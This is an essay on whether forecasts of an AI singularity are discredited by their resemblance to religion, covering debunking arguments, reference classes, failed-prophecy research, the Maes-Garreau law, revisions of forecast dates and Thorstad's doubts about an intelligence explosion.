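The origin of a belief matters when the only evidence for the belief is that someone holds it. A friend's praise for a restaurant is a reason to eat there, unless the friend owns it. The food may still be good, but an owner would have praised it whether or not it was.

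Critics reason about the singularity in the same way. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, calls the hunger for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, thinks believers are too clever to worship God, so they worship technology and hope it will let them live forever. As a debunking argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

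1. People long to escape death, or fear that something will destroy them.
2. These feelings would lead them to expect a singularity whether or not one was coming.
3. They have no independent evidence that one is coming.
4. So their belief is unjustified.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the second is plausible for some believers, such as the colleagues of Pattie Maes who expected to become immortal at about 70. But the argument also needs the premise about independent evidence. If a nervous passenger always thinks the plane is in trouble, his fear is not evidence that it is. But if he points to flames coming from an engine, the other passengers should look.

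Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Diane Proudfoot explains the appeal of digital immortality partly through terror management theory, a theory of how people defend themselves against the thought of death. She adds that this explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis or the claims of religion.

Horgan's change of mind shows that the two questions are separate. In 2008, when he considered the singularity a harmless joke, he debated Kurzweil as the token sceptic at a conference on it. He now takes it seriously, partly because ChatGPT surprised him and partly because the singularity's wealthy believers have gained political power. He still considers immortality and superhuman cyborgs a fantasy. Kurzweil longed to live forever as much in 2008 as he does now, so that longing cannot have changed Horgan's mind.

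The wish to escape death also explains Kurzweil's forecast much better than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die. A critic could say that fear produces their belief, but the sceptics' view can be explained in a similar way, since they may find it comforting to think that their jobs are safe and their children will grow up in a familiar world. Everyone in the dispute has a motive, so motives alone cannot settle it.

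deBoer offers a reason for scepticism that does not depend on motives. He writes that "tomorrow will be more or less like today" is the best bet anyone can make. This is good advice about tomorrow, but not about the next decade. Suppose the chance of a transforming event is 1 in 10,000 each day. Someone who bets against it every morning will almost always win, but the chance that it happens at some point in ten years is about 31 per cent.

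### How much the resemblance is worth

If a debunking argument succeeds, people should stop counting others' belief in a forecast as evidence for it. Suppose an outsider gives a forecast a 10 per cent chance. She then learns that many clever people believe it, which she thinks is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, so she raises her estimate to 25 per cent. If she later discovers that their wishes would have produced the belief whether or not the forecast was true, she should go back to 10 per cent, but she has no reason yet to go lower.

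To go lower, she needs to think that false forecasts resemble religion more often than true ones do. Suppose 40 per cent of true forecasts and 80 per cent of false ones have the resemblance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this forecast is true, given that it resembles religion, is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76

or about 5 per cent. Only the ratio between the two percentages matters. If the resemblance is half as likely for a true forecast as for a false one, the odds that the forecast is true fall by half, here from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18. A forecast that started at 50 per cent would fall to 33, and one that started at 90 would fall to 82.

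The resemblance is therefore legitimate evidence, but it is weak unless the ratio is extreme. The ratio used here is also made up, so it can't replace a measured one.

To measure whether resemblance to religion counts against a forecast, someone would have to collect hundreds of old forecasts, judge how religious each one sounds without knowing how it turned out, and then count whether the religious-sounding ones failed more often than the rest.

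The ratio also depends on which features a forecast shares with religion. Nearly every true forecast of a singularity would describe the approaching end of the present order, so a forecast's sharing this feature with religion is little evidence against it. But evidence about computers gives no reason to expect that dead relatives will return, that everyone will benefit or that the good outcome is certain. Wishful thinking explains these claims well, so it is reasonable to count their resemblance to religion more heavily against them.

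The resemblance to religion should also count for less once someone has examined the evidence for the forecast directly. A doctor who knows only a patient's age uses it to estimate the risk of a disease, but relies on it much less after a clear scan.

### The record of predicted new worlds

A different argument relies on the record of similar predictions. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong user called taw recommended the **outside view**, which means predicting an outcome from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the case. By taw's count, beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, have a success rate of 0 per cent, as do promises of eternal life and beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. On that basis, taw concluded that a singularity was very unlikely, and challenged readers to find a class of cases in which such forecasts did well.

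Even if the count is right, it does not make the probability zero. A simple way to estimate the chance of a first success is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures, or about 0.5 per cent after 200. Evidence that is 20 times as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false would raise this to about 9 per cent.

Readers mostly questioned taw's choice of class. One explained that the method works because things that look alike usually also share the hidden features that determine what happens. Cryonics promises something like a religious afterlife, but it is supposed to work like a heart transplant. Another reader proposed a class of technologies that reverse what people once considered irreversible death, including heart transplants and resuscitation. This reader admitted that the class has a weakness, because its members repair the heart, which is basically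 a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain.

Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he accepted that the outside view works for some problems. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas on average. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days early finished one day early, as they had with similar work in the past. In such cases, the new task resembles the old ones as much as they resemble one another.

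A singularity has no set of close precedents, so people can choose a class of past cases that gives the answer they want. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis".

| Reference class | Who proposed it | Members | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | taw | Religious and other prophecies | Nothing much will happen |
| New modes of growth | Robin Hanson | Animal brains, human hunters, farming, industry | The economy will start to double every week or two |
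| Major changes in how design happens | Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the start of human design | Forecasts based on the past will be far too cautious |
| Beliefs that the future will be just like the past | Yudkowsky, mocking taw | Sceptics' predictions | The sceptics are wrong |

Yudkowsky's test of similarity is fair, and taw's class does badly on it. A prophecy in the Book of Daniel and a forecast based on hardware prices have little in common except the size of the change they predict. But Yudkowsky's own class does no better, since its only two members are billions of years apart. He said he would rather not argue from reference classes at all and would use causal reasoning to make weak, vague predictions.

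Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments, and he complained that they relied on abstract ideas without a good record of use, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a better defence of the outside view than taw's, because the record of similar reasoning becomes a reason for caution and people can still examine the details.

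Other readers pointed out that new worlds have arrived, most obviously with the Industrial Revolution. taw answered that such changes were slow and gradual. A stronger answer is that taw was counting predictions. A transformation nobody predicted shows that transformations happen, but it does not improve the record of people who predict them.

Counting successful predictions is difficult too. A reader called taw said that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union except people who predicted it every year. Another reader recalled that everyone he knew in the intelligence services in the late 1980s expected it to last ten more years at most. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this, and the reader said probably not.

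In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested collecting every prediction of an event that was supposedly unlike anything before it, counting how many came true, and testing which other features of the predictions correlated with success. The reply was that when no reference class is obvious, a forecaster can't invent one and call it an outside view. That is too strict, because such a count would be a useful starting estimate as long as people were still willing to change it when they saw the evidence.

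### The coffee argument

A cruder version of the argument cites past fears that did not come true. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 summarises it with warnings that television would destroy reading, coffee shops would destroy the social order and books would weaken memory. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with fears about coffee.

Scott Alexander calls this kind of warning a "coffeepocalypse" and tried in an essay to work out why anyone finds the comparison convincing. One false alarm shows only that false alarms are possible, which everyone already knew. He compares the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

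Alexander then noticed that people on his own side argue in the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but people have been right to call perpetual motion machines impossible.

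A more generous reading is that each example is meant to remind people of many others. Alexander replies that there are long lists of both false alarms and ignored dangers. People worried too much about video games and marijuana, but too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions before the First World War. To draw a conclusion from the lists, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common, using cases chosen without knowing which list they belonged on. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

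The alarm over coffee may have been partly right. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and according to Alexander, people who organised in them contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

### Forecasts that nobody could confirm

taw put good and evil new worlds in a single class, but a success would have left very different traces in the two cases. If someone in 1700 had correctly predicted that ageing would end by 1800, people would still be celebrating the forecast. If someone had correctly predicted that everyone would be dead by 1800, nobody would be here to record it. Any list of past extinction forecasts therefore contains only failures, however high the risk really was.

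Ryan Briggs pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world, or its transformation by godlike beings, and have always been wrong as far as we know. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* collects replies to him, including the claim that modern arguments are more sophisticated than older ones.

Some researchers think the missing cases bias any risk estimate based on history. They call the histories nobody could have observed the "anthropic shadow". Thomas (2024) argues against this claim in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*. An example from the philosopher John Leslie also suggests that survival can be evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think they meant to miss.

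Suppose history contains 20 independent warnings of extinction. On one theory, each had a 10 per cent chance of being right, and on another, each had a 0.1 per cent chance. The probability of surviving all 20 is about 12 per cent on the first theory and 98 per cent on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after surviving, lower the probability of the first to about 11 per cent. If survivors may not count their survival as evidence, that probability stays at 50 per cent. Survival is therefore either reassuring or uninformative.

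The selection effect also explains away fewer failures than it seems to. Most religious prophecies of the end include survivors who enter a new kingdom, so people would have noticed if one had come true. They would also have noticed most disasters short of extinction, as they did the Black Death and the world wars. The effect does not apply to forecasts of immortality or abundance, so past failures of that kind count in full.

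### Is it faith?

Some critics care less about the record than about the believers' reasons. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, define a class of claims that are both "weighty" and "unseen". They begin from the New Testament's description of faith as being certain of what we do not see. The claim that a singularity will arrive within a century belongs to this class, and they allow three possible views of what could justify it:

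- **Rationalism** requires an argument. In its strong form, a believer needs a proof, and in its moderate form, an argument that makes the conclusion evident.
- **Empiricism** requires direct perception of the being or event in question.
- **Fideism** holds that people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it.

They argue that the abstract arguments for a singularity fail and that observation also counts against one, since a sharp toddler could easily outdo any machine at conversation. They conclude that the belief is fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith rather than reason, and has no place in science. In a longer 2012 version, written with Paul Bello, they add that a singularity might still happen.

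Part of that longer version concerns the philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument assumes that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. Bringsjord and his co-authors answer that this is not certain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity, replied that decades of cognitive science are evidence against that possibility. Chalmers also doesn't need certainty, because a premise that is 90 per cent likely to be true can support a forecast, though it cannot prove one.

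Vinge also replied, agreeing that pure rationalism was useless here but adding that it was not much use anywhere outside mathematics. He said people who plan for the future usually have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some of them had a little faith, because entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but would also give up on many good inventions.

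A LessWrong reader, commenting on the link jfm posted, made a simpler objection. A fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, but most people who expect a singularity think they need evidence and have it. If their arguments are bad, they are mistaken but not fideists. The reader also pointed out that Bringsjord and Bringsjord set out to demolish arguments for the singularity, which they could not do if believers had offered none.

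This objection is right by Bringsjord and Bringsjord's own definition. Their list of options also leaves out the way people justify most forecasts. An epidemiologist who predicts a bad flu season can neither prove nor perceive what will happen next winter, but nobody calls the prediction an act of faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord mention weaker forms of rationalism that might allow such a prediction, but those might also allow some forecasts of a singularity.

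Their comparison of machines with toddlers is also out of date. By 2026, millions of people were having long conversations with machines that conversed better than any toddler. If poor conversation was evidence against a singularity in 2011, good conversation is now some evidence for one. But it is evidence only about whether a singularity will arrive, and gives no reason to think that people will live forever.

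### Proudfoot on uploading

Proudfoot's main argument concerns one of the claims that most resemble religion, the idea that people could become immortal as software. Her objection to Moravec and Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern depends on the logic of identity:

1. Suppose a computer runs a copy of Anna's mind, called A, and A is Anna.
2. A second computer could run an equally exact copy, B, with just as good a claim to be Anna.
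3. If A is Anna and B is Anna, then A is B.
4. But A and B can think different thoughts, and an engineer can delete one without the other, so they are not the same person.
5. So exact copying is not enough to make something Anna.

Running only one copy does not solve the problem, because that copy has no better claim to be the original person than any other that could have been made. A defender can answer, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that identity is not what matters, and that leaving a good enough successor is about as good as ordinary survival. That may be so, but leaving a successor is a smaller promise than living forever.

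Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, agreed with Proudfoot about the parallel with religion but thought her logic was "analytic nitpicking". He argued that people change almost completely between childhood and old age, so strict rules about identity do not apply to them. In his view, continuity makes someone the same person. It would be lost if a machine recreated them decades after death, but not if doctors gradually replaced parts of their living body with electronics. Heylighen therefore rejects resurrection by software but leaves open the possibility of technological immortality.

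Neither of them needs the comparison with religion to make these points. The comparison may have helped Proudfoot find a weak claim, because Christian theologians had faced similar puzzles about how a resurrected person could be the same person who died. But a reader who had never heard of resurrection could follow her argument and would have the same reason to accept it.

### Warnings about the climate and about AI

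An undergraduate essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that climate change should have priority over AI because warnings about AI, unlike those about climate change, resemble evangelical end-times prophecies. The student was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10 per cent from AI and about 0.1 per cent from climate change.

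The essay has some good evidence about track records. In one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all 17 predicted warming and ten got the amount about right. AI researchers, by contrast, promised too much for decades. A British government report criticised this in 1973, and an $850 million Japanese programme ended in disappointment in 1992. The student also observes that climate scientists rely on known causes continuing to operate, while forecasters of a singularity expect a sudden break.

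One commenter, who had worked on climate change for almost ten years, objected that the student was applying the discount to only one side, and pointed to research on apocalyptic thinking among environmentalists. This commenter added that many predictions about the speed of AI progress had also come true, and that the worst outcomes had not happened in either field. Another doubted that most climate scientists predict human extinction, which would mean the student was comparing an extreme claim about AI with a moderate one about the climate. A third asked whether the scientist who proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone could measure the warming, had been closer to a prophet.

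The student replied that the problem was the specific resemblance to religious stories, such as virtual heavens and a single being that remakes the world, rather than alarm in general. When told that some recent forecasts of AI progress had been too cautious, the student accepted that this made the risk somewhat more credible.

Lowering Ord's estimate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent means dividing the odds by about 111. For resemblance to religion to justify that reduction, it would have to be about 111 times as common among false forecasts as among true ones, and nothing in the essay supports a ratio anywhere near that. The student's evidence about track records is a much better reason to question Ord's estimate, and it doesn't depend on the resemblance.

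### Which forecasts it weakens

The best version of the comparison combines the record of failed prophecies with a demand for independent evidence. People have often predicted new worlds and have nearly always been wrong, and some of the causes of those predictions, such as the fear of death, remain. A forecast of this kind should therefore start with a low probability, which should rise only as far as the evidence justifies. The philosopher David Thorstad asks for better evidence of an intelligence explosion for reasons unrelated to religion.

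Resemblance to religion counts little against claims about the singularity's arrival, because people can now check many of them against working machines. It counts more against claims about the aftermath, and most against Moravec's forecast that the dead will return. Amodei's forecast for medicine is only slightly weakened, since he gives reasons drawn from the history of biology and says where they might fail. Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with AI and expand their consciousness is weakened more, because his growth curves are no evidence for it and he obviously wants it to be true.

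It is harder to say whether the resemblance counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. Few people wish for extinction, and the failure of past extinction forecasts may be less informative than it looks. But without strong evidence about what a superintelligence would want, their near-certainty deserves no more trust than a confident prediction of paradise.

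## What do forecasters do when their dates change or pass?

Many critics who compare singularity forecasts with religion predict that when a promised date passes, the forecasters will explain the failure away and promote their belief harder than before. This prediction comes largely from a psychology book about a small group near Chicago that was waiting for a flood.

### The flood of December 1954

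Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she predicted from these messages that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former Christian missionaries.

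The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. They wanted to test their theory that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and have fellow believers around them, will keep believing even after events prove them wrong. They expected such people to then try to convert others, because new converts would reassure them that they had been right.

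According to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the group made little effort to win converts before the predicted flood and turned most reporters away. On 20 December its members removed all metal from their clothes, practised a password and waited for a saucer, which did not come. Early the next morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. In the book's account, members then contacted the newspapers themselves. In 1957 Festinger published his general theory of **cognitive dissonance**, which holds that conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable and that people change what they think to reduce the discomfort.

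### What the archive shows

Thomas Kelly's *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) compares *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. Kelly argues that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it.

His first objection is that the group was seeking converts long before the flood was due. By May 1954 Martin was already receiving messages to "spread the news". Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and according to the book, apparently none of them printed his letter. But Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, and a second letter in the October issue.

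Kelly also compares the book's accounts of two visits. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the book presents this as eager recruiting. The psychologists had some reason to treat the visits differently, because by the 18th the saucers had already failed to arrive when first expected. For the same reason, Kelly's evidence from the last few days before the predicted flood is weaker than his evidence from the spring and summer, which came before any prediction had failed.

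His second objection is that the psychologists helped to cause what they reported. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered with a speech about how much he had given up, and said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light. We can't know whether she would have written something similar without him.

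The third objection concerns what happened after the prophecy failed, when the group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin later taught under another name, and her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly, the volumes contain no defense of the prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

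Kelly describes Martin's statement as recanting, but saying that the rescue was never meant to be physical is also a way to avoid admitting that the prophecy failed. Martin and the Laugheads kept their belief in messages from space, and the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 on the word of a different medium. Kelly does not count this as persistence, because only the specific prophecy had been refuted. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly is assessing whether the group's prediction survived, which it did not, while Gulyas is looking at the outlook that had made it believable, which did survive.

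### Other failed prophecies

Later researchers mostly did not find the increase in preaching. According to Kelly, a 1962 study of Pentecostals who had expected a catastrophe found neither lasting conviction nor more recruiting. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting.

Researchers disagree more about whether groups survive at all. Dawson (1999) found 17 further studies, covering at least 12 religious groups, and concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy, though for more complicated reasons than Festinger and his colleagues gave. Kelly replies that researchers notice surviving groups more easily. Suppose 100 groups make a failed prediction and 10 survive it. If researchers study 80 per cent of the survivors and 5 per cent of the groups that dissolve, about 64 per cent of the groups in the literature will be survivors.

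The Millerites are the best-known religious movement to survive a failed prediction. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, read a prophecy of 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as 2,300 years, counted them from 457 BCE, and expected Christ to return by March 1844. When that date passed, another preacher in the movement proposed 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of people expected Christ that day, and most of them gave up the belief when he did not come. Miller admitted he had been wrong about the date but still expected Christ to return soon until he died in 1849. A minority decided that the date was correct but that it marked the start of a new stage of Christ's work in heaven, which nobody on earth could see. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this minority and now has more than 20 million members.

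Besides the study of Martin's group, the evidence for cognitive dissonance includes laboratory experiments, but a large replication of a standard one did not find the effect the theory predicts. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes the test, which had nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories asked students to write in favour of higher tuition fees. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice. Students who argued for higher fees did move towards that view, but those with a choice moved no more than those without one. This leaves open whether they changed their minds because of discomfort or because they had thought of good arguments. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication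 Fails*, defend the result and say it raises substantial concerns about the reliability of this type of experiment.

People sometimes find ways to keep a belief after its prediction fails, as the Adventists did, but critics have no well-supported law for predicting that they will. Critics therefore have to look at singularity forecasters' own record to determine how they behave.

### Do forecasters pick dates that save them?

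Some critics see a religious motive in the first date a forecaster chooses. The "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed in 2007, says that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment when it could still save them. The law is partly named after Pattie Maes, whose colleagues expected to upload their minds at about age 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data, so they can no longer be checked.

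*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. In 55 cases, he and Sotala could also estimate the year the predictor would die, and they calculated the gap between the two years. For example, if someone who could expect to live until 2040 predicted AI for 2043, the gap would be three years.

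Of the 55 predictions, 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law, though they didn't say how many such cases chance would produce. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each predictor's expected death, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window, not many fewer than the actual 12.

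AI Impacts tried another method, measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they thought AI was. It used the 65 predictions that were left after it removed duplicates, survey averages and some biased entries, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say it was 50 years away and a 70-year-old would say 10, so the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost zero.

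These tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for mind uploading or a singularity, where the wish to escape death could have more influence on forecasts. Kurzweil's dates are only suggestive. He was born in 1948 and will turn 81 in 2029, when he expects human-level AI. He expects longevity escape velocity at about the same time.

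### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. A date in that range is close enough to make work on AI seem important, but far enough away that the predictor won't soon be embarrassed by a failed prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. The column they used to identify experts instead recorded how people had reached their predictions, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictors correctly, 54 per cent of researchers working on general AI expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. The error does not affect the test of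 lifespans.

An honest forecaster can also keep saying "twenty years". Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of no arrival in 20 years is 0.966^20, or about 50 per cent, so the median date is 20 years ahead. After ten years without AI, the median date is still 20 years ahead. If the forecaster was unsure about the 3.4 per cent, those ten years should lower that estimate, and the date would recede even faster. A receding date therefore counts heavily only against someone who had claimed to be more certain of the date, for instance by being 90 per cent sure that AI would arrive in a particular decade.

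### Three records of revision

Kurzweil has hardly revised his dates. He first gave 2029 in 1999 and 2045 in 2005, and he repeated both in 2024. Much happened in those 25 years, including the failure of many of his predictions for 2019. A forecaster who was learning from events would probably have moved a date by a year or two at some point, even if later news had moved it back. His supporters instead see the consistency as a sign of a good method.

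The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025, has moved its dates both earlier and later. At publication, its members considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The group's new model, published at the end of that year, also gave later dates for fully automated programming, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

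Newspapers exaggerated the change. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several compared its old most likely year with its new median. The two can differ widely in a single forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A reporter who compared the two would report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

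In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Forecast dates are sensitive to this figure. If AI had to handle tasks 64 times as long as it can now, the six doublings required would take 42 months at seven months each, but about 26 months at 4.25 months each.

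The median crowd forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was around 2040 in late 2022 and around 2031 at the end of 2024, but by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032. The median that month for an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, was August 2028. The harder question's requirements include assembling a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics can delay its date while other abilities improve.

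### Telling an update from a rescue

An honest forecaster and a believer protecting a prophecy may both change a date, so the change alone is weak evidence of learning. The evidence is stronger if the forecaster said beforehand what would lead them to change the date. Reasons given only after a disappointment, like Martin's message about the light, are easy to invent.

The direction of the changes can also help show whether a forecaster is following the evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, but expects to lower this to 30 per cent next year, should lower it now. Years of little progress will make a forecaster's date a little later, but surprising progress should sometimes make it earlier.

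Outsiders can judge how forecasters handle a changed or missed date only if the old forecasts remain available and keep their original meaning. Martin's later followers knew almost nothing about the flood she had predicted. The Adventists kept their date but changed what was supposed to have happened on it.

| | Kurzweil | AI Futures | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons named in advance | In part, through his bet on the Turing test | In part, because its published model ties dates to measurable trends | No, since forecasters need not give any |
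| Movement in both directions | No movement | Later in 2025, earlier in April 2026 | Much earlier, then slightly later |
| Old forecasts on record | Yes, in his books | Yes | Yes, automatically |
| Original claim kept | Doubtful for some predictions | Mostly, though people dispute what "2027" promised | Yes, through written criteria |

Kurzweil does worst on the last row of the table. He graded his own predictions for 2009 generously, and he replaced his promise that people would live as long as they want with the smaller claim that they would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to life expectancy every year. But he has not reinterpreted his forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and his bet with Mitchell Kapor on that forecast will make doing so difficult.

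The AI Futures forecasters do better, but on little evidence. Their two revisions went in opposite directions, which would happen half the time if each were equally likely to go either way. They chose a title that encouraged the misunderstanding they complain about, and did not add a clear explanation to the foreword until later. The charge that they invented their uncertainty after the fact is wrong, though, because the median forecasts they published with the story were later than its dates.

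Metaculus passes most of these tests partly because of how the site works. Its median forecast can shift when new people join, even if no one changes their mind. Such a shift is therefore weak evidence about how a committed believer reacts to disappointment.

None of the three has yet had a main date pass, as Martin's group did, and those dates are for the arrival of AI. Of the revisions here, only Kurzweil's retreat from immortality clearly changes a claim about the world afterwards, and it looks the most like an attempt to rescue a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date for extinction, so they have no such date to revise.

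Sceptics can also protect a belief by reinterpreting it. In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord counted machines' poor conversation as evidence against a singularity. A sceptic who relied on that argument then and now says conversation never mattered has changed the original claim's meaning, much as the Adventists did.

The critics' prediction about Kurzweil can be tested if no computer has passed the agreed Turing test by the end of 2029. The critics will have been wrong about him if he then plainly says he was wrong. If he instead says the test measured the wrong thing, that will support their case much better than *When Prophecy Fails* did.

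## What standards should such forecasts meet?

Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test will be fairly easy to settle because he and Mitchell Kapor agreed the terms in advance. Forecasts of the world after a singularity rarely come with terms for judging them, and philosophers disagree about what standards they should meet. Some ask for much stronger evidence, while others would prefer that people spend less time on such forecasts.

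### Strong claims and strong evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) starts from the rule that an implausible claim needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence. To raise a claim's probability from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the evidence must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

The claim he examines is that an intelligence explosion will make AI systems hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He thinks its supporters underrate how much they are assuming. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In a model by Nick Bostrom, it increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives four reasons to expect slower growth:

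- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.
- A process is only as fast as its slowest part. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation but not the rest, the whole computation can never run more than ten times as fast.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
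- Extra computing power buys less and less. Exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

Thorstad finds no evidence strong enough to outweigh these reasons. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and cited Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people and helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will last.

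Bostrom's argument has more structure. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

If more intelligent systems supply more effort while further improvement gets easier, growth explodes. Bostrom inferred that improvement does get easier by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold.

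Readers of a summary by Harris on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth can accelerate even when ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a given time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes under seven. The total stays below four years, however many doublings there are. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and growth slows down. Returns diminish in both cases, so whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly they diminish. Someone defending Thorstad's paper answered that diminishing returns were only one of several reasons for doubt in the paper, and that it never treated them as decisive.

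Another reply is to defend a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, separates a weak version from a strong one, and claims in its abstract that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. One critic questioned the paper's assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of useful AI researchers. The co-author asked readers to imagine copying a talented researcher called Ava, who could retrain and have new ideas just as other people do. The critic thought a few copies would be useful, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

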